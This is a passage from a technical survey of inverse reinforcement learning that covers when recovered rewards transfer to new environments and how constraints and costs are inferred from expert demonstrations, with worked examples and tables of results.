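| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Optimal | State and action | One given environment | Assumed, by requiring the target's feasible set to contain the source's |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023 | Entropy-regularised or similar | State and action | A range that includes all small changes to some law | Exact only if the reward is identified up to a constant |
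| Rolland and colleagues, 2022 | Entropy-regularised, in several environments | State and action | One given environment | Exact if the shared shaping terms are shaping terms in the target |
| Skalse and Abate, 2024 | Optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised | State, action and next state | Any other transition law | Never guaranteed |
| Skalse and Abate, 2024 | The same three | The same | Any other discount factor, if actions matter | Never guaranteed |

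Skalse and Abate's theorem about transition laws relies on redistributing reward between an action's outcomes, so it doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. The recovered reward then transfers to the slower version of the source. Their theorem about discount factors relies on shaping, so it may not apply if the observer excludes shaped rewards, for instance by considering only rewards for a single transition. These restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them.

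### Measuring the difference between environments

In practice, the observer has a finite number of recordings and can find only a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that optimising such a reward in a different environment can produce a poor policy, even if the true reward could be identified from the experts' exact policies.

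Their example has two states, two actions and a reward of 1 in the second state. In one source environment, actions have no effect, so the entropy-regularised expert chooses at random. In the other, one action in the first state raises the chance of remaining there by β, and nothing else the expert does has any effect. The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is 0.1, the expert avoids that action only 52.4% of the time, and under the mirror-image reward, which is −1 in the second state, it would do so 47.6% of the time. Both experts are therefore nearly optimal under the mirror image. An agent that optimises the mirror image in a target where its actions matter loses 4.81. (This figure fits a target where the agent chooses between the states only in the first one. The paper's formula puts the choice in the second, which would give a loss of about 1.1.)

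Instead of asking only whether two environments share non-constant shaping terms, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the angles between their spaces of shaping terms. Each space has S dimensions within the SA-dimensional space of rewards. The principal angles between them are defined one at a time:

1. Find the direction in each space that comes closest to a direction in the other. The angle between the two is the first principal angle, θ₁.
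2. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already chosen, to get θ₂, and continue until there are S angles.

The first angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The second is above zero exactly when the spaces share only the constant rewards, so it gives the same result as the rank test and also shows how narrowly a pair passes. The largest angle, θ_max, is zero only if the two spaces coincide. A singular value decomposition gives all the angles.

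### Two bounds on the loss

A single pair of inequalities leads to both of their main results. Let dist be the Euclidean distance between two rewards after removing the part of their difference that is a shaping term in a given environment. An agent that optimises one reward there has a loss under the other that satisfies

(σ/2) dist² ≤ loss ≤ dist²/(2η),

where the loss includes the entropy bonus. The constant η depends on the regulariser, and σ on how clearly the expert's policy reveals differences in reward. The inequality on the left says that if an expert is nearly optimal under the recovered reward, that reward must be close to the true one, apart from shaping in the source. The inequality on the right turns a small distance in the target into a small loss.

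With two experts, suppose each loses at most ε̂ under the recovered reward. The error in the reward must then lie close to the shaping space of both source environments. If the spaces meet at a wide angle, only errors close to a constant qualify. If they are almost parallel, a large error can be close to both. Under any target transition law, the loss is therefore at most

ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) ),

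where θ₂ is the angle between the sources.

With one expert, the data say nothing about the part of the error that is a shaping term in the source. But if the observer limits the size of rewards, this part cannot be larger than D, the greatest distance between any two allowed rewards. In the target, the loss is at most

(2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max },

where θ_max is now the angle between source and target. More recordings reduce ε̂, but they don't affect the term that contains θ_max.

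The two-state example has only two angles, so θ₂ and θ_max are the same. The table gives the angle between the original environment (γ = 0.9) and each of three altered versions. The third column shows how well the altered version would work as a second source, and the fourth shows how well it would work as a target for a reward recovered from one expert in the original. Lower values are better in both columns.

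| Altered environment | Angle | 1/sin²(θ₂/2), as a second source | sin² θ_max, as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of the actions swapped | 84° | 2.2 | 0.99 |
| Half of all moves fail | 2.7° | 1,800 | 0.0022 |
| One move in five fails | 0.7° | 27,000 | 0.00015 |

An environment that is hard to transfer to is a good place to watch the expert a second time.

The one-expert bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny change to the environment can ruin a transfer, because the bound relies on a limit on rewards, which their result does not assume. If one move in a thousand fails in the target, shaping can make an agent prefer s0 only if the shaping function differs by about 10,000 between the two states, and a limit on rewards rules out a difference that large.

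The constants in these bounds are very large. With λ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the two-expert bound for the original and swapped environments multiplies ε̂ by about 3 × 10¹⁸. Much of this multiplier comes from a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), because the analysis allows for actions that the expert almost never plays. Replacing the usual entropy with the Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, removes this factor and lowers the multiplier to about 4 × 10¹². The bounds are useful for comparing environments, but not for deciding how many recordings to collect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't expect similar guarantees for optimal experts without further restrictions on the reward, because the inequality on the left requires an expert who plays every action.

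### Finding a reward that fits several experts

Both bounds start from a reward under which all the experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find one with an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. For each expert's environment, find a nearly optimal policy for the current reward and sample trajectories from it.
2. Compare how often these trajectories and the expert's recordings visit each state and action.
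3. Raise the reward where the experts go more often, lower it where they go less often, and bring the result back within the allowed limits.

The output is the average of the rewards from all rounds. For K experts, on the order of K/ε̂² recordings of each expert and K²/ε̂² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to make every expert's loss at most ε̂ with high probability. Each round requires solving a forward problem for every expert.

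They tested the method on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability β. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The targets were a grid with a south wind and a windless grid with the effects of the actions rearranged. Stronger winds increased the second principal angle between the sources. As the theory predicts, the recovered reward was then closer to the true one and the loss in both targets was smaller. They used between 1,000 and a million recordings per expert, which is a lot for a small grid.

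### Estimating the reward and the target values together

Even when a normalisation determines which reward to use, the observer still has to estimate it and then plan in the target. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether it is better to do this in two stages or all at once. Their theory covers discounted infinite-horizon problems and allows the source and target to differ in transition law, discount factor and λ. The observer has recordings of an entropy-regularised expert in the source, and recorded transitions from any policy in the target.

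The two-stage method, called modular, first solves the source equation that turns the expert's log-probabilities into a normalised reward, then puts this reward into the target's Bellman equation. If the first stage doesn't solve its equation exactly, the remaining error carries over directly into the target's reward.

The coupled method solves for the source and target functions together, as a minimax problem. It chooses one set of functions to satisfy both equations and a second set to reveal where they fail. Near the solution, this has the same effect as adding a correction to the target equation. The correction subtracts the change in the reward caused by any remaining error in the source equation, so the effect of that error cancels to first order.

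Coupling does not remove the errors from estimating the two transition laws. Hao and colleagues also point out that the coupled method solves a larger problem, so it won't be better in every sample. For finite sets of candidate functions, both methods have bounds on the squared error in the target's Q-values that shrink as 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of source and target transitions. The bound on the policy's loss scales with the square root of this sum, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

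They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states, 8 actions and episodes of 20 steps. The source data had only 2,500 episodes, compared with 25,000 in the target. The table shows averages over ten datasets with ten runs each.

| λ in the target | Squared error in state values, modular | Squared error in state values, coupled | Policy loss, modular | Policy loss, coupled |
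|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

Coupling cut the error in state values by about 90% but the policy's loss by only 1 to 4%. A policy depends on the differences between Q-values in the same state, so an error shared by all the actions does not affect it. The coupled method is therefore worth using mainly when an observer needs to know how much reward a policy will earn. Neither method protects against a false normalisation, because both give the same answer with unlimited data.

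### Choosing where to watch the expert

If the observer can choose where the expert acts, the best choice is an environment that reveals what the earlier ones left unclear. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm based on this idea, with guarantees for finite horizons. The expert is entropy-regularised with a known λ, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the observer picks an environment from a fixed list and sees m recordings of the expert there.

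The algorithm measures the information in an environment by the curvature of its optimal value as the reward weights change. The higher the curvature in some direction, the fewer recordings the observer needs to estimate the weights in that direction. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Cycle through the list until the estimated weights are reliable enough to calculate curvatures.
2. In each later round, pick the environment that offers the most information relative to what the observer has already collected.

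After n rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list is at most of order d⋆d_U/(nm), ignoring logarithmic factors. d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the list can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the recordings. The length of the list affects only the first phase. If the observer keeps cycling through the list instead, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, which is worse when the list is long and most of its environments are redundant. The guarantee requires that the first phase take up at most half the rounds and that m not be too large.

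If the target isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term for the directions that affect behaviour in the target but that no environment on the list reveals. Choosing better environments from the list cannot reduce this term. The term is zero if the list reveals every direction that affects behaviour in the target. This condition is the finite-horizon counterpart of requiring the shared shaping terms to be shaping terms in the target.

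Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten environments, and the learner received 100 recordings. In the uniformly diverse lists, the environments all differed from one another by about the same amount. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, some were similar and others differed more. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100.

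| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy imitated across many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With recordings from only one environment, copying the policy worked better than learning a reward. The features allowed a separate reward for every state and action, so the data could not distinguish a reward that transfers from one that doesn't. Learning a reward worked better once the recordings came from several environments, though a single policy trained to imitate the recordings from many environments came fairly close when the list of environments was uniformly diverse.

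Choosing actively from the start worked best, although the guarantee covers only the version that cycles first. Villin and colleagues conclude that the cycling phase the guarantee requires is longer than necessary. The advantage was larger in a second test with 100 random mazes, where active choice from the start needed 20 recordings to match cycling with 100. Active choice often selected mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

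### A check before reusing a reward

An observer who knows both the source and the target can test a planned transfer before relying on it:

1. List everything that changes, including the transition law, the discount factor and the target agent's own objective.
2. Find the ambiguity that remains after all the recordings and any restrictions on the reward. For entropy-regularised experts, this consists of the shaping terms that the sources share and the restrictions allow. If they are all shaping terms in the target, the transfer is exact.
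3. Otherwise, set limits on the reward and compare the target policies that matter. For each pair, two linear programmes give the largest and smallest difference in value over the fitting rewards.
4. Reuse the reward if the same policy comes out best throughout. If that policy is the expert's own, copying it would do just as well.
5. If different rewards favour different policies, watch the expert in an environment where those rewards predict different behaviour.

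In the two-state example with an entropy-regularised expert, λ = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour differ only by a constant and in how much shaping they add to s1 relative to s0. The bounds on rewards restrict this relative shaping to between −1.58 and 0.53, and it is 0 for the true reward.

If one move in five fails in the target, every reward that fits the recordings leads a reward-maximising agent to move in s0 and stay in s1, so the transfer is safe. In the swapped environment, rewards with a number above −0.5 send the agent to s1, and those below −0.5 send it to s0. We can't tell from the recordings which is right, but we probably could from a few dozen of the expert's decisions in the swapped environment, because the expert would head for s1 there 71% of the time under the true reward and only 29% of the time under the reward for copying.

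## Experts who act under constraints

A driver who never uses the bus lane may dislike it, or may only be obeying the law. The driving would look the same in either case until the law changed. The methods described so far assume that the expert was free to take any action, so they would attribute the driver's choice to the reward. If the expert acted under constraints, the observer must work out which parts of the behaviour come from the reward and which from the constraints.

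### Rewards, costs and a budget

In a constrained decision problem, each action has a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the expected discounted cost must stay within a budget b. We can state the problem in terms of the occupancy measure d, which scales discounted totals so that a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 1. The expert chooses d to

maximise Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b.

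The choice must also be one that some policy can produce, so d must be non-negative and satisfy, for every state s′,

Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ_s,a P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. All these conditions are linear, so this is a linear programme. The budget cuts a slice off the polytope of possible occupancy measures.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in s0, every action in s1 costs 1, and the budget is 0.45, so the expert may spend at most 45% of its discounted time in s1. Any deterministic policy that leaves s0 spends at least 47% of its time in s1, so the best deterministic policy within the budget stays in s0 and earns nothing. An expert that chooses each action at random spends exactly 45% of its time in s1, and no policy within the budget earns more. A constrained expert may therefore have to randomise, whereas an unconstrained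 expert always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

The standard way to analyse such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty. A Lagrange multiplier ρ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for each unit of cost, so the expert maximises the reward r − ρc without any limit. At the right value of ρ, either the expert uses exactly its budget or ρ is zero.

In the example, the right value of ρ is 1, which makes r − ρc zero for every action. An entropy-regularised expert with this reward chooses at random, as it should. But for an optimal expert, every policy is equally good, including those that exceed the budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) give a similar example with a single state. They prove that the unconstrained problem with reward r − ρc has the same solution as the constrained one if the regulariser is strictly convex, as entropy is, because each problem then has only one optimal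 occupancy measure.

The result also requires that some policy gives every action positive probability in every state and stays strictly within the budget. This rules out a budget of zero, where an entropy-regularised expert would need an infinite penalty to avoid a forbidden action completely.

### Known constraints, unknown reward

If the observer knows the costs and the budget, the price gives a quick way to find all the rewards that fit. The expert acts like an unconstrained expert with reward r − ρc, so we can apply the earlier formula to that reward and then add ρc back:

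r(s, a) = λ log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + ρ c(s, a).

Here v is any function of the state and ρ is any non-negative number, but ρ must be zero if the expert uses less than its budget. If there are several constraints, each has its own ρ. For an optimal expert who visits every state, −ζ(s, a) replaces the logarithm.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this from the geometry of the occupancy measures. The rewards that fit are the gradient of the regulariser at the expert's occupancy measure plus the normal cone there. The normal cone has up to three parts:

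- The shaping terms are always present.
- Each active constraint, meaning one whose budget the expert uses up, adds its cost multiplied by any non-negative number.
- Each action that the expert never takes adds the freedom to lower that action's reward.

An active constraint adds ambiguity because it hides how much further the expert would have gone without it. One of the paper's examples has a single state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2, and λ = 1. An unconstrained expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. An observer who ignores the constraint would infer that the rewards differ by ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10, while one who knows about it can conclude only that they differ by at least that much.

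The same thing happens in the two-state example with a budget of 0.45. The expert chooses at random, so an observer who considers only state-dependent rewards and ignores the budget would conclude that s0 and s1 are equally rewarding. An observer who knows the budget would correctly conclude that s1 is at least as rewarding as s0, but could not tell by how much. With a budget of 0.7, the constraint would not be active, because the unconstrained expert spends only 64% of its time in s1. The observer could then identify the reward as before.

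### Why entropy matters

The third part of the normal cone disappears for an entropy-regularised expert. The gradient of the entropy becomes infinite as the probability of an action approaches zero, so this expert gives every action positive probability. If no budget is active, only the shaping terms remain, which is the result of Cao and colleagues.

Other regularisers don't guarantee this. In an unconstrained example with rewards 0 and 2, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy term with a penalty of half the sum of the squared action probabilities. The expert then always takes the better action, and the observer learns only that its reward is at least 1 higher than the other's. The sparse Tsallis entropy, which some imitation methods use, can also lead the expert to give some actions zero probability. Identification up to shaping therefore depends on the expert trying every action,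 which a strictly convex regulariser does not by itself ensure.

### Moving to new constraints

An observer may want to know what the expert would do under a different budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition for exact transfer to new transition laws is that the reward is identified up to a constant. The same condition covers every budget, including no budget. If only the budget changes, shaping does not affect the predicted behaviour, but the unknown multiple of the cost can.

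In the two-state example, rewards of 1 and 3 for s1 both fit the random choices under a budget of 0.45. Without the budget, the expert would head for s1 71% of the time under the first reward and 94% under the second. If the budget fell to 0.3, the expert would behave the same way under both. With a single constraint, this holds for any tighter budget that the expert can meet. The expert uses up the new budget under every reward that fitted before, and adding a multiple of the cost to the reward changes the value of all policies with the same expected cost by the same amount. An observer can therefore predict the effect of tightening an active constraint, but not of relaxing it.

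Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour check this with a rank test like the earlier one for features, but add the costs as columns beside the shaping terms. The behaviour identifies the reward if and only if the zero reward is the only combination of features that is also a combination of shaping terms and costs.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, and it requires the observer to know the transition law. In the example, it fails if the reward and the cost both depend only on being in s1, because the two columns are then the same. It succeeds if the cost applies to moving instead. The observer can then tell the reward and the cost apart, because a cost on moving makes the expert move less often from both states, while a preference for s1 makes it move more often from s0 and less often from s1.

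### Recordings and a test on a grid

With finite data, the observer can look for the reward under which the expert loses least compared with the best policy that respects the constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the number of recordings this takes when the reward is a weighted sum of m features, no feature exceeds R in absolute value, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward loses at most ε under the true one if the observer has

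32 R² log(2m/δ) / ε² recordings of log(ε/(8R)) / log γ steps each.

With 36 features, R = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound comes to about 23,000 recordings of 42 steps each. The number of states does not appear in it. If the expert is entropy-regularised, the learned policy's action probabilities are also close to the expert's. The absolute difference, summed over actions and averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most √(2ε/λ), or 0.45 if λ = 1. The guarantee applies to behaviour under the original constraints and doesn't show that the recovered reward is close to the true one.

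They tested these results on a grid of 36 squares where 10% of moves end in a random neighbouring square. Two squares had a reward of 0.5, and the expert could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two restricted areas. The observer knew the expert's exact occupancy measure and allowed rewards either on the 20 edge squares or on all 36. Allowing rewards only on the edge squares passes the rank test, but allowing them on all 36 fails it because the cost of entering a restricted area is a combination of the 36 features. The table gives the loss under the true reward, including the entropy bonus.

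| Observer | Squares that may have a reward | Loss with the limits in place | Loss without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits | 20 | Below 10⁻¹² | Below 10⁻¹² |
| Knows the limits | 36 | Below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

An observer who ignores the constraints can explain why the expert avoids the restricted areas only by giving those areas a low reward. With 36 squares, the observer can fit the expert's behaviour fairly well this way. (In theory the fit could be perfect, so the remaining loss of 0.010 is presumably an optimisation error.) But the low reward still keeps the agent out after the constraints are removed, so the method that fits the constrained behaviour better does worse without them.

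In a second test, as the number of recordings rose from 10 to 10,000, the policy error shrank towards zero for the observer who knew the constraints but stayed large for the one who ignored them. Limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values gave rewards much closer to the truth than limiting their Euclidean norm. The first limit favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, as the true reward was.

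### Known reward, unknown constraints

Sometimes the observer knows what the expert wants but not what it has to avoid. For example, a car's destination may be obvious, while the safe distance to other cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a rule such as never hitting a pedestrian is more natural as a constraint than as a penalty in the reward. Its method chooses the constraints that make the recorded behaviour most likely.

 

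*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how most methods for inferring an expert's constraints alternate between two steps. They find the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, then forbid whatever that policy does that the expert avoids, and repeat until the policy matches the expert's. These methods assume that the observer knows the reward, because many combinations of a reward and a constraint explain the same behaviour. For instance, an expert who stays in s0 may prefer s0 or may be unable to enter s1 safely.

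An observer who knows neither the reward nor the constraints can still learn some safe behaviour from several safe experts. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so any weighted average of safe occupancy measures is also safe, whatever rewards the experts were pursuing. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proposes CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) for this case and proves that the policies CoCoRL produces are safe. The paper also proves that recovering a reward alone cannot guarantee safety.

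### The feasible cost set

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea of a feasible set from rewards to costs. A cost is feasible if it makes the expert's policy optimal for the known reward within the budget. They keep the set minimal by leaving out costs that aren't needed to explain the behaviour.

The results cover two cases. In the first, the constraint is hard, meaning the budget is zero and costs are never negative, so the expert can never take a costly action. In the second, the constraint is soft, meaning the budget is positive, so the expert can take some costly actions, but its policy must be deterministic.

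Define the cost advantage of an action like the reward advantage, with costs in place of rewards. In the implicit form of the set, a cost is feasible if every action meets one of these conditions:

- If the expert plays the action, its cost advantage is zero.
- If the expert does not play it and its reward advantage is positive, its cost advantage is positive.
- If the expert does not play it and its reward advantage is zero or less, its cost advantage is zero or less.

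The second condition explains why the expert passes up a better reward. The third keeps the set minimal, since an action that earns no more than the expert's does not have to be prohibited.

The explicit form is

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) Adv^r(s, a) + V^c(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^c(s′),

where Adv^r is the reward advantage, V^c is the expert's expected discounted cost from each state, and ζ is non-negative. To satisfy the second condition, ζ must be strictly positive wherever the reward advantage is positive. Under a hard constraint the expert never incurs a cost, so V^c is zero. The cost is then positive for the actions that would have earned more and zero for all others. Its size doesn't matter, because a zero budget forbids any positive cost.

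Soft constraints are harder to handle. The expert must be deterministic, because one that mixes a low-cost action with a high-cost one reveals only their average cost. But if another policy would earn more reward, the expert's cost must equal its budget exactly. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, a deterministic expert can meet this condition at only a few budgets for given costs. The expert who may spend 45% of its time in s1 does not have one of these budgets, so it does not fit the assumption.

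The three conditions also don't guarantee that the expert is optimal under a soft constraint. Suppose there is one state and the average cost may not exceed 5. The expert always takes an action with reward 5 and cost 5. A second action has reward 10 and cost 6, and a third has reward 4 and cost 0. All three conditions hold, but an agent that takes the second action five times out of six and the third otherwise has the same average cost and earns an average reward of 9. For the expert to be optimal, there must be a single price ρ such that no action's reward advantage exceeds ρ times its cost advantage, and no such price exists here.

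### What an expert who stays in s0 reveals

Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 1 in s1 and 0 in s0, and sees an expert with a zero budget stay in s0 forever. Moving to s1 and staying there would give a return of 9, so the constraint must rule it out. The two basic explanations are that "move" has a positive cost in s0 or that both actions have a positive cost in s1.

The observer can rule out the possibility that only one of the actions in s1 is costly. If only leaving s1 were costly, the expert could go to s1 and stay there. If only staying were costly, the expert could alternate between the states and earn 4.7. Two explanations remain, and recordings of the expert staying in s0 can't show which is right, however many there are. The table shows how the two differ elsewhere.

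| Situation | If "move" is costly in s0 | If both actions are costly in s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment, starting in s0 | Stay in s0 | Stay in s0 |
| Original environment, starting in s1 | Stay in s1 | No safe policy exists |
| Effects of the actions swapped, starting in s0 | Choose "stay" and go to s1 | Choose "move" and remain in s0 |

When the effects are swapped, an agent that relies on the wrong explanation violates the constraint at its first step, and no policy is safe under both explanations.

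Yue and colleagues' feasible set contains only the first explanation. They define costs only for states where the expert has a policy, and no policy in s1 respects the constraint if both actions there are costly. If the expert would stay in s1 when placed there, the formula gives moving a reward advantage of 9 in s0 and −9 in s1, so only moving in s0 receives a cost. The observer should therefore check whether the expert can act safely in s1 before relying on the set.

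### Exploring to find the costs

To estimate the feasible cost set, the learner must estimate the transition law and the expert's policy. Errors in either affect the reward advantages, which determine where the formula places a cost. Yue and colleagues give two exploration algorithms for discounted infinite-horizon problems. As with feasible rewards, each cost in the true set must be close to some cost in the estimated set, and vice versa. The error is the difference in expected discounted cost.

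The first algorithm, BEAR (Bounded Error Aggregate Reduction), explores like the simple version of AceIRL, but seeks out uncertainty about costs instead of rewards. It stops when the largest uncertainty divided by 1 − γ is at most ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and writing R_max and C_max for the largest reward and cost, it needs at most

σ² SA / ((1 − γ)² ε²) samples, with σ = γ C_max [ (3 + γ) R_max/g + 1 − γ ] / (1 − γ)².

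Here g is the smallest non-zero reward advantage in absolute value. Since σ contains 1/(1 − γ)², the bound grows as the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ). It also grows quickly as g shrinks, because it is hard to tell whether a small advantage is positive. In the two-state example g is 9, and the formula gives about 9 × 10⁷ samples for ε = 0.1 and costs up to 1. If g were 0.1, it would give about 5 × 10¹¹.

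The second algorithm, PCSE (Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration), explores only with policies that might still be optimal, meaning those whose estimated cost is below or close to the budget and whose estimated reward is close to the best. Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's bound and a second expression that shrinks as the budget tightens. As stated, the second expression never lowers the bound, because it divides by the smallest squared cost advantage, which is always zero. AceIRL's bound has the same problem.

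The evidence for PCSE is therefore experimental. In four grids where 5% of actions were random, PCSE needed fewer samples than the other five exploration strategies. In two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden squares did not affect the expert's best route. An agent relying on the inferred constraints to reach a different destination could enter those squares.

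The guarantee has another limitation under a hard constraint. It bounds the error in the size of a cost, but with a zero budget, a cost of 0.001 forbids an action just as a cost of 1 does. A learner that slightly overestimates the reward advantage of a harmless action can therefore forbid that action and still satisfy the guarantee.

### A separate cost or a corrected reward

Since a penalty can replace a constraint, an observer could look for a correction Δr such that the expert is optimal for r + Δr without any constraint, instead of recovering a separate cost function. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches.

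The correction seems to need less data than the cost. With uniform sampling from a generative model, the upper bound for the correction is 4γ²R_max²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), whereas the bound for the cost grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶ and also depends on g. At γ = 0.9, the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 100. The correction doesn't require the learner to work out which actions have a positive reward advantage. Both are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the cost needs more data, but the correction also converged faster in the experiments.

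The separate cost carries over better to new rewards. Suppose that "move" is forbidden in s0 in the two-state example, and the observer explains this by a correction of −10. Moving is then worth −10 + 9 = −1, so the agent stays. If the reward in s1 doubles, moving is worth −10 + 18 = 8, and the agent breaks the constraint. It also breaks the constraint if the reward stays the same but γ rises to 0.95, because moving is then worth −10 + 19 = 9. An agent with a separate cost and a zero budget stays in s0 in both cases.

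Yue and colleagues work through a similar failure on a grid of ten squares with γ = 0.7. The direct route to a reward of 10 crosses a forbidden square, so the expert goes around it. With a correction of −3 on that square, the direct route is worth 1.9 where the routes split, and the detour is worth 2.4. In the target environment, the reward is 20 and some squares along the detour move the agent at random. The direct route is now worth 6.8 and the detour about 4.0, so the agent crosses the forbidden square.

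A larger penalty would have prevented this. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a penalty above R_max/(1 − γ) outweighs anything an agent could gain by breaking the constraint, so it works like a prohibition. But the expert's behaviour only shows that the penalty is large enough for the source environment, so an observer who wants a safety margin has to add it.

A separate cost helps less when the dynamics change. Yue and colleagues prove that under a hard constraint, an inferred cost keeps the agent away from every state-action pair that breaks the constraint in both the source and the target, but it gives no protection where the forbidden pairs differ. For example, if s1 itself is dangerous and the effects of the two actions are swapped, the forbidden action in s0 changes from "move" to "stay", so a cost on "move" penalises the wrong action.

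Under a soft constraint, even the pairs that overlap lose this guarantee, because the inferred cost can include a shaping term that cancels only under the source's dynamics. A separate cost still works better with new rewards, because the price can adjust. In the example with a budget of 0.45, the price of 1 reduces the corrected reward for s1 to zero. If the reward for s1 rises to 2, an entropy-regularised agent with the old correction spends 64% of its time there, well over the budget. For an agent that knows the cost and the budget, the price rises to 2 and the time spent in s1 stays at 45%.

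Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four grids with hard constraints. In the target environments, the share of random actions rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The corrected rewards led to unsafe policies, while the separate costs led to safe policies that earned about as much reward as the expert. A fixed penalty can't handle this kind of increase in reward, so the test shows that the failure can occur but not how often it would in practice.

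Safety alone is easy to achieve, since an agent could forbid everything the expert didn't do. To also limit the loss of reward, Yue and colleagues adapt the one-expert transfer bound from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024). The loss in the target environment stays small if the largest principal angle between the two transition laws is small and the inferred cost works well with the target's reward under the source's dynamics. The theorem assumes that the true constraints are the same in both environments and that the agent regularly visits every state where a safe action exists.
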